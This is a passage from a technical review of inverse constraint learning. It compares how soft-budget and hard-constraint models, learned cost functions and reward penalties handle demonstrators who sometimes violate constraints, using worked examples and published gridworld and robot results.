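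Both figures are upper bounds, so part of the gap between them may come from the proofs rather than the problems. The bound for cost functions also grows when a forbidden action is only slightly more rewarding than the expert's choice. In the gridworld experiments, though, the reward correction converged faster in the original environment.

The reward correction did worse after transfer. In their example of a hard constraint, a path through an unsafe state has a reward of 2 and a safe path has a reward of 1. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe state lowers the first path's reward to 0.9, so the agent takes the safe path. In a new environment, the rewards are 2.1 and 0.9. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's reward only to 1.0, which is still above 0.9, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A constraint against the unsafe state would still exclude that path.

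A correction of −10 would have explained the original behavior equally well and kept the agent safe in both environments, so the failure depends on choosing a correction close to the smallest one that works. With a soft constraint, a larger correction does not solve the problem, because it would prevent violations that the demonstrator accepted.

In four gridworlds, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively, and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents with the old correction entered forbidden cells. With the learned cost functions, agents' costs converged to zero and their rewards approached the expert's. The researchers got a similar result on the half-cheetah after multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and adding noise to the robot's observations, though with only three training runs.

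This is good evidence against reusing a fixed penalty. It does not contradict Hugessen and colleagues, who recommend a new multiplier for each task, because the experiments keep the old correction unchanged.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* avoids part of this problem without estimating a cost function or a budget. Its method, SafeQIL, replaces the task reward with a safety penalty in states unlike the demonstrated ones, so raising the reward in such a state cannot offset the penalty. The two-action example has only one state, and the demonstrator is always in it, so both actions would keep their full reward and the penalty would not hold the agent below 88%.

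### Soft constraints in the same comparison

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a learned cost function no longer guarantees safety when the constraint is soft. They argue that it still transfers better than a reward correction, because changing the reward does not affect it. In one of their gridworlds, they set the budget to 0.015 and raised the goal reward in steps from 1 to 2. The agent with the reward correction stayed within the budget up to a reward of 1.4 and exceeded it from 1.6 on. The agent with the learned cost function stayed within the budget at every reward level tested.

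The pattern matches the two-action example, but the constraint here is barely soft. A visit to a costly cell after three steps has a discounted cost of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, so the agent could make such a visit in at most 4% of episodes.

Yue and colleagues also show how a change in the environment can make a learned cost function fail. Their example, simplified here by leaving out discounting, has a budget of 0.8 and a shortcut through a cell with a true cost of 1. The expert always avoids the shortcut. A learner who knows the budget can infer only that the cell costs more than 0.8, and may settle on 0.85. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds 90% of the time. The shortcut's expected cost is then 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 under the learned cost function, which is within the budget, but 0.9 under the true one, which exceeds it. A demonstrator who had used the whole budget would have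 revealed more about the cost.

The theory of Yue and colleagues excludes most demonstrators that spend their budget exactly, because it assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic whenever the constraint is soft, and such demonstrators usually have to randomize in some state. They make this assumption because their theory characterizes the possible cost functions by comparing actions in each state, and it requires any two actions that the expert uses in the same state to have the same expected total cost. In the two-action example, the demonstrator takes one action 75% of the time and the other 25%, so this rule would require equal costs and reject the true ones, 0 and 1.

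### The demonstrator's average cost as the budget

In a single task, Kim and colleagues limit the agent to the expert's average cost, which is too low a limit if the constraint is slack. For example, a demonstrator seen only at a reward of 0 takes the second action half the time, which sets the limit at 0.50. An agent that kept this limit in the task with a reward of 3 would be safe, but it would earn an average reward of 1.50 when the true budget allows 2.25.

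With several tasks and a known cost function, the demonstrator's highest average cost on any task is a better estimate of the budget. In the table, the averages rise from 0.50 to 0.73 and then stay at 0.75. This plateau suggests a budget, because under a fixed penalty the use of the second action keeps rising toward 100%.

Using the highest average as the estimate exaggerates the budget when samples are small. If the true rate is 75%, a record of 20 choices has a 23% chance of showing 85% or more. With ten such records, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. It is safer to fit one budget to all the data, or to average over the tasks in which the constraint is clearly active.

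A new task has no demonstrations from which to set a cost limit, so Kim and colleagues fix the limit at zero when they learn from several tasks. Each task has its own reward, but all tasks share one environment and one cost function. The algorithm trains one policy per task, then picks the cost function that best separates all these policies from all the experts. It considers only cost functions under which every expert's total cost is zero or less.

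Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1, so a limit of zero does not make the constraint hard. Subtracting 0.75 from both costs in the two-action example gives −0.75 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. Taking the second action 75% of the time then has an average cost of zero. The budget is now part of the cost function, and an observer who knows that some action had a true cost of zero can recover it.

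Their guarantee for new tasks assumes that experts satisfy the true constraint on average over tasks, but the algorithm requires every expert to satisfy it. If demonstrators share one budget across tasks, as in the example with high-paying and low-paying days, demonstrators on high-paying days exceed the average limit. The algorithm would discard the true cost function before the search begins.

Given enough tasks, an agent trained under one of the learned cost functions is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the experts on future tasks of the same kind, in both reward and true cost. This guarantee too is an average over tasks, so the agent may exceed the limit in some of them. The required number of tasks grows with the square of the precision, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions.

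### How many tasks would determine the cost function

Kim and colleagues also give a condition for recovering the cost function itself. The observer needs as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. None can be a mixture of the others, and each must use the whole budget. In a seven-by-seven grid with eight actions, that means 392 tasks. The true cost function gives all these experts the same average cost, and Kim and colleagues conclude that, up to scale, it is the only cost function that does so.

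That conclusion is too strong, because adding a constant to every cost gives another solution. The experts' demonstrations therefore determine the cost function at best up to scale and an additive constant, and the constant matters because it changes the budget. Fixing the budget at zero removes the ambiguity in the constant, but some ambiguity from potential shaping may remain.

Kim and colleagues add that an agent needs accurate costs only where its tasks may lead it. Their multi-task experiment supports this view. A simulated ant had to reach ten places in a maze, where it could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. From demonstrations of all ten tasks, the method approximately recovered the walls, and its agents matched the experts' rewards and violations after one round.

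A network trained on one task added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not work either. Pooling the tasks thus helps the observer find where the costs are. The experiment provides little evidence about tolerated violations, because the experts had no need to walk through walls.

Later users of the method have not always kept the expert's cost as the limit. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the policy step with a user-chosen threshold. Their own algorithm then classifies states as safe or unsafe instead of using an average cost, with a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.6 that they picked for each of four simulated systems.

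### Safe sets from demonstrators with unknown rewards

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* makes the strongest case against replacing constraints with learned rewards. Its first argument, about a single task, is that in some CMDPs every optimal policy is random, while an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. So without an entropy bonus, any reward function that makes the 75% mixture optimal also makes it optimal to take the second action every time.

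An entropy bonus removes the first problem but not the second: there may still be no single penalty that fits two tasks. Without the bonus, the penalty would have to be 2 when the reward is 2, and 3 when the reward is 3. With the bonus, it would have to be 0.90 and 1.90, respectively. Kim and colleagues reply that this argument does not apply to their method, because it rescales the learned cost separately for each task. They are correct, and this rescaling amounts to letting the penalty vary between tasks.

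The paper's own method, CoCoRL, needs neither rewards nor a fixed penalty. It represents each demonstrator by average feature totals, such as time spent speeding, and assumes that costs are weighted sums of these features. If two policies stay within a budget, any mixture of them does too, so CoCoRL treats every mixture of the demonstrators as safe and everything else as potentially unsafe. The boundaries of this safe set are linear limits on the features, and each one gives a cost function and a budget for a new CMDP.

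Suppose three groups of demonstrators take the second action 50%, 73% and 75% of the time. CoCoRL infers that anything between 50% and 75% is safe. The observer has found the true budget, 75%, without knowing any rewards, but the lower limit of 50% is an artifact of the demonstrations. In a new task where the second action has a reward of −1, an unconstrained agent would take it 27% of the time, but CoCoRL would make the agent take it 50% of the time.

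Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of demonstrated behavior may perform very badly in a new task. The CoCoRL paper replies that no larger set of policies is safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the current set, some constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. In this example, knowing that only the second action can have a positive cost would let us drop the lower limit.

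CoCoRL accepts demonstrators who violate a rule on individual trajectories, as long as their averages stay within the budget. But it has to estimate those averages from samples, and one overestimate can extend the set of policies it treats as safe beyond the true limit. The paper gives the number of trajectories that will probably keep any excess below a chosen tolerance, and halving the tolerance quadruples this number.

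The CoCoRL gridworld experiments are the closest published test of a budget against a shared penalty. Each ten-by-ten grid had 20 goals and ten cells that the agent could visit only up to a random limit, so the constraints were soft. One competing method was given every demonstrator's reward and learned a single penalty shared by all of them. It still produced unsafe policies, as did two other methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe across 100 random grids, including when the goals or the chance of a random move changed.

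In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. It remained safe, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the optimizer found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The competing methods mostly avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but violated speed limits and safe distances. These violations became more frequent after the task changed, and the paper suggests that the size of the penalty was no longer right.

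Learning the rewards along with the constraint can hide a budget completely. Shah and colleagues' method, which learns separate preferences for each group of demonstrators, searches for shared constraints only among states that nobody visited. Suppose two groups in the two-action example have true rewards of 1 and 3 for the second action, and each has a budget of 0.75. They take that action 73% and 75% of the time. An observer who attributes these rates to preferences alone would infer rewards of 1.00 and 1.10. The groups would seem to have nearly the same preferences, and the observer would have no violations left to explain with a constraint.

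## What happens when a hard-constraint model is fitted to soft-constraint behavior

A hard-constraint model classifies every action as allowed or forbidden, so it cannot represent an action that a demonstrator uses in moderation. An observer who fits such a model to a demonstrator with a violation budget may infer no rule, a fixed penalty or a total ban. The result depends partly on how the observer treats recorded violations and what budget the agent gets when it plans.

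### The likelihood of a prohibition

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a deterministic environment and a demonstrator who favors high-reward trajectories exponentially. If C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, a trajectory τ has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ) / T) · 1_C(τ) / Z(C),

where R(τ) is its total reward and T the temperature. The indicator 1_C(τ) is 1 if the trajectory contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ) / T) over all trajectories that C allows.

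Forbidding more trajectories makes Z(C) smaller and each remaining trajectory more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. In the two-action example, banning the second action removes 88% of the probability, so each demonstration of the first action becomes about 8.4 times as likely. With ten demonstrations, all of the first action, the ban would be more than a billion times as likely as no constraint.

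Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. The published algorithm avoids that by forbidding one state, action or feature at a time and stopping when the next addition would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold. At each step, it adds the constraint that rules out the most remaining probability. After any number of steps, the chosen set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

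The method worked well on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It used a reward learned from walks through the empty space and identified the obstacle, but also flagged three cells outside it. A prohibition is a natural model there because people avoid an obstacle entirely.

### One violation removes the constraint

If a single demonstration contains a forbidden pair, its indicator is zero, which makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero. In the two-action example, the demonstrator uses both actions, so the model can't forbid either. The learner infers no constraint and takes the second action 88% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 75%.

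The error is larger for more careful demonstrators. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the demonstrator takes the second action once in 100 choices. The hard-constraint model still can't ban that action, so it still predicts that the demonstrator will take it 88% of the time. The log-likelihood of these choices is −211 with no constraint and −5.6 with a budget of 0.01, but the hard-constraint model can't represent that budget.

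With a hard-constraint model, more data can move the observer from one wrong conclusion to another. If a demonstrator breaks a rule on 5% of trajectories, ten demonstrations have a 60% chance of containing no violation, in which case the observer infers a total ban. A hundred demonstrations have a 0.6% chance of containing none, so the observer almost certainly infers that no constraint exists.

In larger tasks, the model may ban something harmless instead. The courier with no entropy bonus divides the days evenly between the school street and the ring road and never takes the back road. With no constraint and a temperature of 1, the model predicts 67% for the school street, 24% for the ring road and 9% for the back road. The model can ban only the back road, because the courier uses the other two. Banning it raises the predicted use of the school street to 73%, further from the true 50%.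 The ban improves the fit by 0.094, so the threshold of 0.1 used in the paper's main results would only just prevent it.

If the candidate constraints are limits of different strictness, the inferred constraint is the strictest one that no demonstration exceeds. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h, used on a road where the limit is 100 km/h. If one recorded driver briefly reaches 130 km/h, the inferred constraint can prohibit only speeds above 130 km/h.

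An observer who can recognize violations could discard the demonstrations that contain them. In the two-action example, only the 25% of demonstrations that take the first action would remain, and the observer would infer that the second action is banned. An agent that obeys this ban earns nothing, while the demonstrator earns 1.5 on average.

### A prohibition that turns into a penalty

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend this likelihood to continuous states and actions by replacing the indicator with a neural network. The network's output ζ(s, a) should be 1 for an allowed pair and 0 for a forbidden one. With ζ(τ) as the product of the outputs along a trajectory, the log-likelihood per demonstration is

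ℓ = E_D[R(τ) / T + ln ζ(τ)] − ln Σ exp(R(τ) / T) ζ(τ),

where E_D is the average over demonstrations and the sum runs over all trajectories.

Since exp(R / T) · ζ equals exp((R + T ln ζ) / T), the modeled agent behaves as if each step reduced its reward by a fixed penalty of −T ln ζ(s, a). This penalty would be infinite, and so prohibit the action, only if the network's output ζ were exactly 0. The network ends in a sigmoid, whose output is always above 0, so a demonstrated violation no longer eliminates the constraint.

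In the two-action example, if the output for the first action is 1, the best-fitting output for the second is 0.41. This output acts as a penalty of 0.90, just as a feasibility of 0.41 did in VICRL. The gradient that Anwar and colleagues derive leads to the same output, because it is zero when the agent and the demonstrator take the second action equally often.

Gaurav argues that maximum entropy and Bayesian methods assume a hard constraint because their likelihood contains an indicator, and gives this as a reason to use the alternating method instead. The objection applies only to likelihoods with an indicator. Replacing the indicator with an exponential penalty gives a likelihood that fits an agent with an active budget, at least within one task.

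Anwar and colleagues' full objective also includes a regularizer that subtracts δ|1 − ζ(τ)| for the demonstrator's and the agent's trajectories, to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary. If a demonstrator never takes the second action, the likelihood outweighs the regularizer and still drives ζ toward 0.

With the 75% demonstrator, the regularizer outweighs the likelihood. The likelihood is flat at ζ = 0.41, so the regularizer pushes ζ up. Above that point, the likelihood pulls ζ back with a slope of at most 0.13, but the regularizer pushes it up with a slope of at least 0.37 at a weight of 0.5, the value used in two of the paper's experiments. As a result, ζ rises to 1, the penalty disappears, and the agent returns to 88%. This calculation assumes that the regularizer averages over trajectories, as the likelihood does.

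### A penalty that turns into a ban

As in VICRL, the policy step treats 1 − ζ as a cost, here with a budget close to zero. If ζ is 0.41 for the second action and the budget is 0.01, the agent may take that action at most 1.7% of the time. If the budget is zero, the agent may not take it at all. The same value of ζ therefore penalizes the action moderately in the likelihood but nearly prohibits it in planning.

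Anwar and colleagues give a proof that this policy step produces the behavior the hard-constraint likelihood assumes. The proof uses a separate Lagrange multiplier for each trajectory, which is zero if the trajectory is within the budget and infinite if it is not. The actual policy step uses a single multiplier for the average over all trajectories. This difference disappears in the case they intend, where every cost is 0 or 1 and the budget is zero, but it matters when the network has learned a cost such as 0.41.

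They also point out that a budget of exactly zero would leave no permissible policy, because the sigmoid never outputs 1, so every action has some cost. They say they use a very small budget instead, although their list of settings gives 0.0 for every task, perhaps because of rounding. With a true zero, the multiplier would keep rising, and reward would have less and less influence on the agent's policy.

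Further training can again lower the learned cost until the agent is back at 75%, which for a budget of 0.01 happens at a cost of about 0.013. With a budget of zero, no learned cost brings the agent back to 75%. The agent always takes whichever action has the lower cost, the next updates raise that action's cost, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

The table shows how several models fitted at a reward of 2 would behave if the reward for the second action changed.

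| Fitted model | Use at reward 1 | Use at reward 2 | Use at reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True budget of 0.75 | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| No constraint, after a recorded violation | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Ban, after discarding violations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output of 0.41 used as a penalty | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Output of 0.41 used as a cost, with a budget of 0.01 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

At a reward of 1, the model with no constraint predicts perfectly because the true constraint is slack. A test on such a task would not reveal that the observer had missed the constraint.

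None of this counts against the method in the setting Anwar and colleagues designed it for. They taught simulated robots to stay out of a forbidden region, and the robots matched the experts' performance, as did an adversarial imitation learner. When they transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, only the constraint from their own method let the robots earn as much reward as an expert.

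### Violations nobody chose

In a random environment, a demonstrator can break a prohibition by accident. McPherson and colleagues use a grid with moves in eight directions, where each move has a 10% chance of going in one of the seven unintended directions, or about 1.4% for each. A demonstrator who takes five steps beside a forbidden cell has a 7% chance of slipping into it. Over 100 such trips, the chance of no slip is below 0.1%, so a likelihood that gives visits to the cell zero probability would almost certainly rule out the true constraint.

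A zero-risk rule would not work either. Every move from a neighboring cell could end in the forbidden one, so the rule would have to forbid the neighboring cells too, then their neighbors, and so on. In a connected grid, only the goal would remain allowed, because the agent can stop there.

McPherson and colleagues avoid this by keeping their limit on the risk of each step high enough that every cell has a permitted action. In this grid, the limit must be at least 1.4%. Any limit from 1.4% to just under 90% allows slips and forbids deliberate moves, so the 25% they used in their test gives the same rule as 2% or 80% would.

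But a single deliberate move into the cell raises the estimated limit to 90%, so the constraint no longer forbids anything. The method can therefore handle accidental violations, but not a demonstrator who sometimes decides a violation is worthwhile.

The appendix of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that someone has removed every demonstration that ended in a forbidden state, and adjusts the probabilities to match. Suppose hikers choose equally often between a safe path and one with a 40% chance of falling into a ditch. If the records leave out all falls, the risky path makes up only 37.5% of the remaining trips. The adjustment corrects for this selection, but the missing trips would have shown how often the hikers fall.

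### The reverse error

Fitting a soft-constraint model can also turn an absolute prohibition into a small violation budget. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-action example never takes the second action in 100 choices. With a uniform prior on the budget between 0 and 1, the posterior mean is about 1%, and 95% of the posterior lies below 2.9%. An agent that uses the full 1% budget will break the prohibition about once in 100 choices.

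The penalty model has no best estimate here, because a higher penalty always makes these demonstrations more likely. If training stops at a penalty of 5, the agent takes the forbidden action 4.7% of the time when the reward is 2 and 73% of the time when it is 6.

A budget fixed in advance leads to a different problem. Suppose the courier may never use the school street and takes the ring road every day, while the observer applies the alternating method with a budget of 0.5 and costs between 0 and 1. If the ring road costs 0, the agent can use the school street on half of all days, even at the maximum cost of 1. To reproduce the ban, the method has to give the harmless ring road a cost of 0.5, so that using it every day takes up the whole budget.

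This error shrinks as the observer estimates the budget from more data. After 10,000 choices without a violation, the posterior mean of the budget is 0.01%. The hard-constraint model does not improve in the same way when the demonstrator has a budget. An observer who doesn't know which kind of rule applies is therefore better off estimating a budget and then deciding whether to treat a very small one as zero.

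### Gaurav and colleagues' comparison

Gaurav and colleagues compared their alternating method with two others on six tasks with known costs. One was Anwar and colleagues' hard-constraint learner, with a budget of zero. The other was an adversarial imitation learner, which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's and lowers the agent's reward where the two differ.

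The first table gives the mean squared error of the learned cost function. The second gives the behavior mismatch, which measures how far the agent's visits would have to shift to match the demonstrator's. Its units vary between tasks. All figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs, and lower is better.

| Task | Cost error, alternating method | Cost error, hard-constraint learner | Cost error, imitation learner |
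|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Gridworld B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |
| CartPole (move right) | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 0.12 ± 0.03 |
| CartPole (middle) | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |

| Task | Mismatch, alternating method | Mismatch, hard-constraint learner | Mismatch, imitation learner |
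|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 1.73 ± 0.47 | 1.76 ± 0.25 |
| Gridworld B | 1.26 ± 0.62 | 2.15 ± 0.92 | 1.29 ± 0.07 |
| CartPole (move right) | 1.63 ± 0.89 | 12.32 ± 0.48 | 1.80 ± 0.24 |
| CartPole (middle) | 3.04 ± 1.93 | 13.21 ± 1.81 | 7.23 ± 3.88 |
| Ant | 6.84 ± 1.29 | 9.50 ± 2.84 | 8.02 ± 2.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.16 ± 7.49 | 7.50 ± 4.97 | 14.38 ± 2.36 |

The alternating method had the lowest cost error on all six tasks and matched the demonstrator best on five. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but much weaker evidence that the hard-constraint learner did worse because it assumed a hard constraint.

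The gridworlds are the clearest reason for doubt. Gaurav and colleagues set the budget to 0.99 there to exclude any cell with a cost of 1. (An average of 0.99 would still let a randomizing agent enter one such cell on 99% of its runs.) If the demonstrators avoided these cells, a hard constraint was the correct model. Yet on gridworld B the hard-constraint learner's cost error was 0.21, against 0.04 for the alternating method. Something other than the type of constraint can therefore produce a gap of 0.17, and the gaps on the two CartPole tasks, where the constraint is soft, are only slightly larger at 0.19.

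Tuning may explain part of this result, since Gaurav and colleagues mostly kept the published settings for the hard-constraint learner. They report that it did not perform as expected on gridworld B and the middle version of CartPole, and that it may need tuning for each task. They used a regularizer weight of 0.6 throughout, which would be more than enough to erase a soft constraint in the two-action example. The alternating method also trained for longer on CartPole, with up to 12 million simulated steps compared with 2 million for the hard-constraint learner.

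CartPole still provides the best evidence of a real mismatch. The cart may start in a costly position, so no policy can keep to a budget of zero. Gaurav and colleagues report that the hard-constraint learner found roughly the right constraint on the move-right version, but its behavior was by far the furthest from the demonstrator's. A budget that the agent can't meet would keep the multiplier rising and produce this pattern, but poor tuning of the policy step could also produce it.

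On HalfCheetah, the hard-constraint learner matched the demonstrator's behavior better, with a mismatch of 7.50 against 10.16. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the difference to the hard-constraint learner finding a better policy, and note that their own cost function was much more accurate.

HalfCheetah's budget of 15 looks generous because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays out of the forbidden zone for the first 189 steps could spend the remaining 811 inside it. If a hard constraint reproduces the demonstrations about as well as a soft one, the demonstrators probably used little of this budget.

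Some of the budgets are uncertain. Gaurav's thesis repeats the original paper's error figures but lists a budget of 20 for both CartPole tasks and 15 for the ant, while the paper lists 50 and 30 for the CartPole tasks and 5 for the ant. At least one of the lists is probably wrong.

The imitation learner's agent maximizes r + ln(1 − c), so −ln(1 − c) is a penalty and the learner is not a hard-constraint model, though it is easily mistaken for one. In the two-action example, if the second network separates agent from demonstrator as well as possible, training settles with the agent at 85% and with costs of 0.38 and 0.53 for the two actions. These similar costs are consistent with Gaurav and colleagues' observation that the imitation learner spreads its constraint over too many states and actions.

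Gaurav and colleagues tested only their own algorithm in the two experiments most relevant to the mismatch, one on the slippery gridworlds and the other with the larger budgets of 2.99 and 5.99.

### New methods with the same assumption

Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT method still requires the constraint to hold with probability one at every step. KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. The method learns a model of the environment from demonstrations, simulates small changes to the demonstrator's actions, and keeps the changes that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator is optimal and always obeys the constraint, each of these alternatives must break it at some step. The method can then use them as examples of violations without anyone actually violating the constraint.

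This works well when the demonstrators obey the constraint. On five simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with an earlier method that also had data from agents that might break the constraint.

The argument fails for a demonstrator with a budget, since a higher-reward alternative may still be permissible on any single trajectory. When the courier takes the ring road, the school street would have given 1 more unit of reward, so the method treats the school street as a violation. The next day the courier takes the school street, and the method treats it as allowed. One term in the training objective penalizes assigning demonstrated behavior a cost above zero, and another penalizes assigning the simulated alternatives a cost below a positive margin. With only these two terms, the school street's cost would settle between zero and the margin. The method treats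 any cost above zero as unsafe, so the agent would avoid a street that the courier uses on half the days.

### An experiment that would isolate the mismatch

A fair test would change only the constraint model and keep the demonstrations, network, policy training and amount of tuning the same. The demonstrators should follow a known cost function, with budgets ranging from zero to too loose to bind, in a task where violations increase reward. The experimenters should measure how often the demonstrators commit violations. The two-action example predicts the following errors, in percentage points, in how often the second action is used.

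| Demonstrator's budget | Hard model, all demonstrations kept | Hard model, violations discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 87 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 63 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 75 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 88 |

If the experimenters keep all demonstrations, the error should jump at the first violation and then decline as the budget grows. If they discard those with violations, the error should grow steadily with the budget. Poor tuning would be unlikely to produce either pattern, and it would also cause errors at a budget of zero, where the hard-constraint model is correct.

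A smaller version could use the gridworlds with budgets of 2.99 and 5.99 and demonstrators trained under those budgets. The experimenters would run the hard-constraint learner twice, once with its usual budget of zero and once with a budget equal to the demonstrators' average cost under the current cost function. If the second run closes most of the gap to the alternating method, the zero budget was the main cause of the gap. If the gap remains, the training procedure is the more likely cause.
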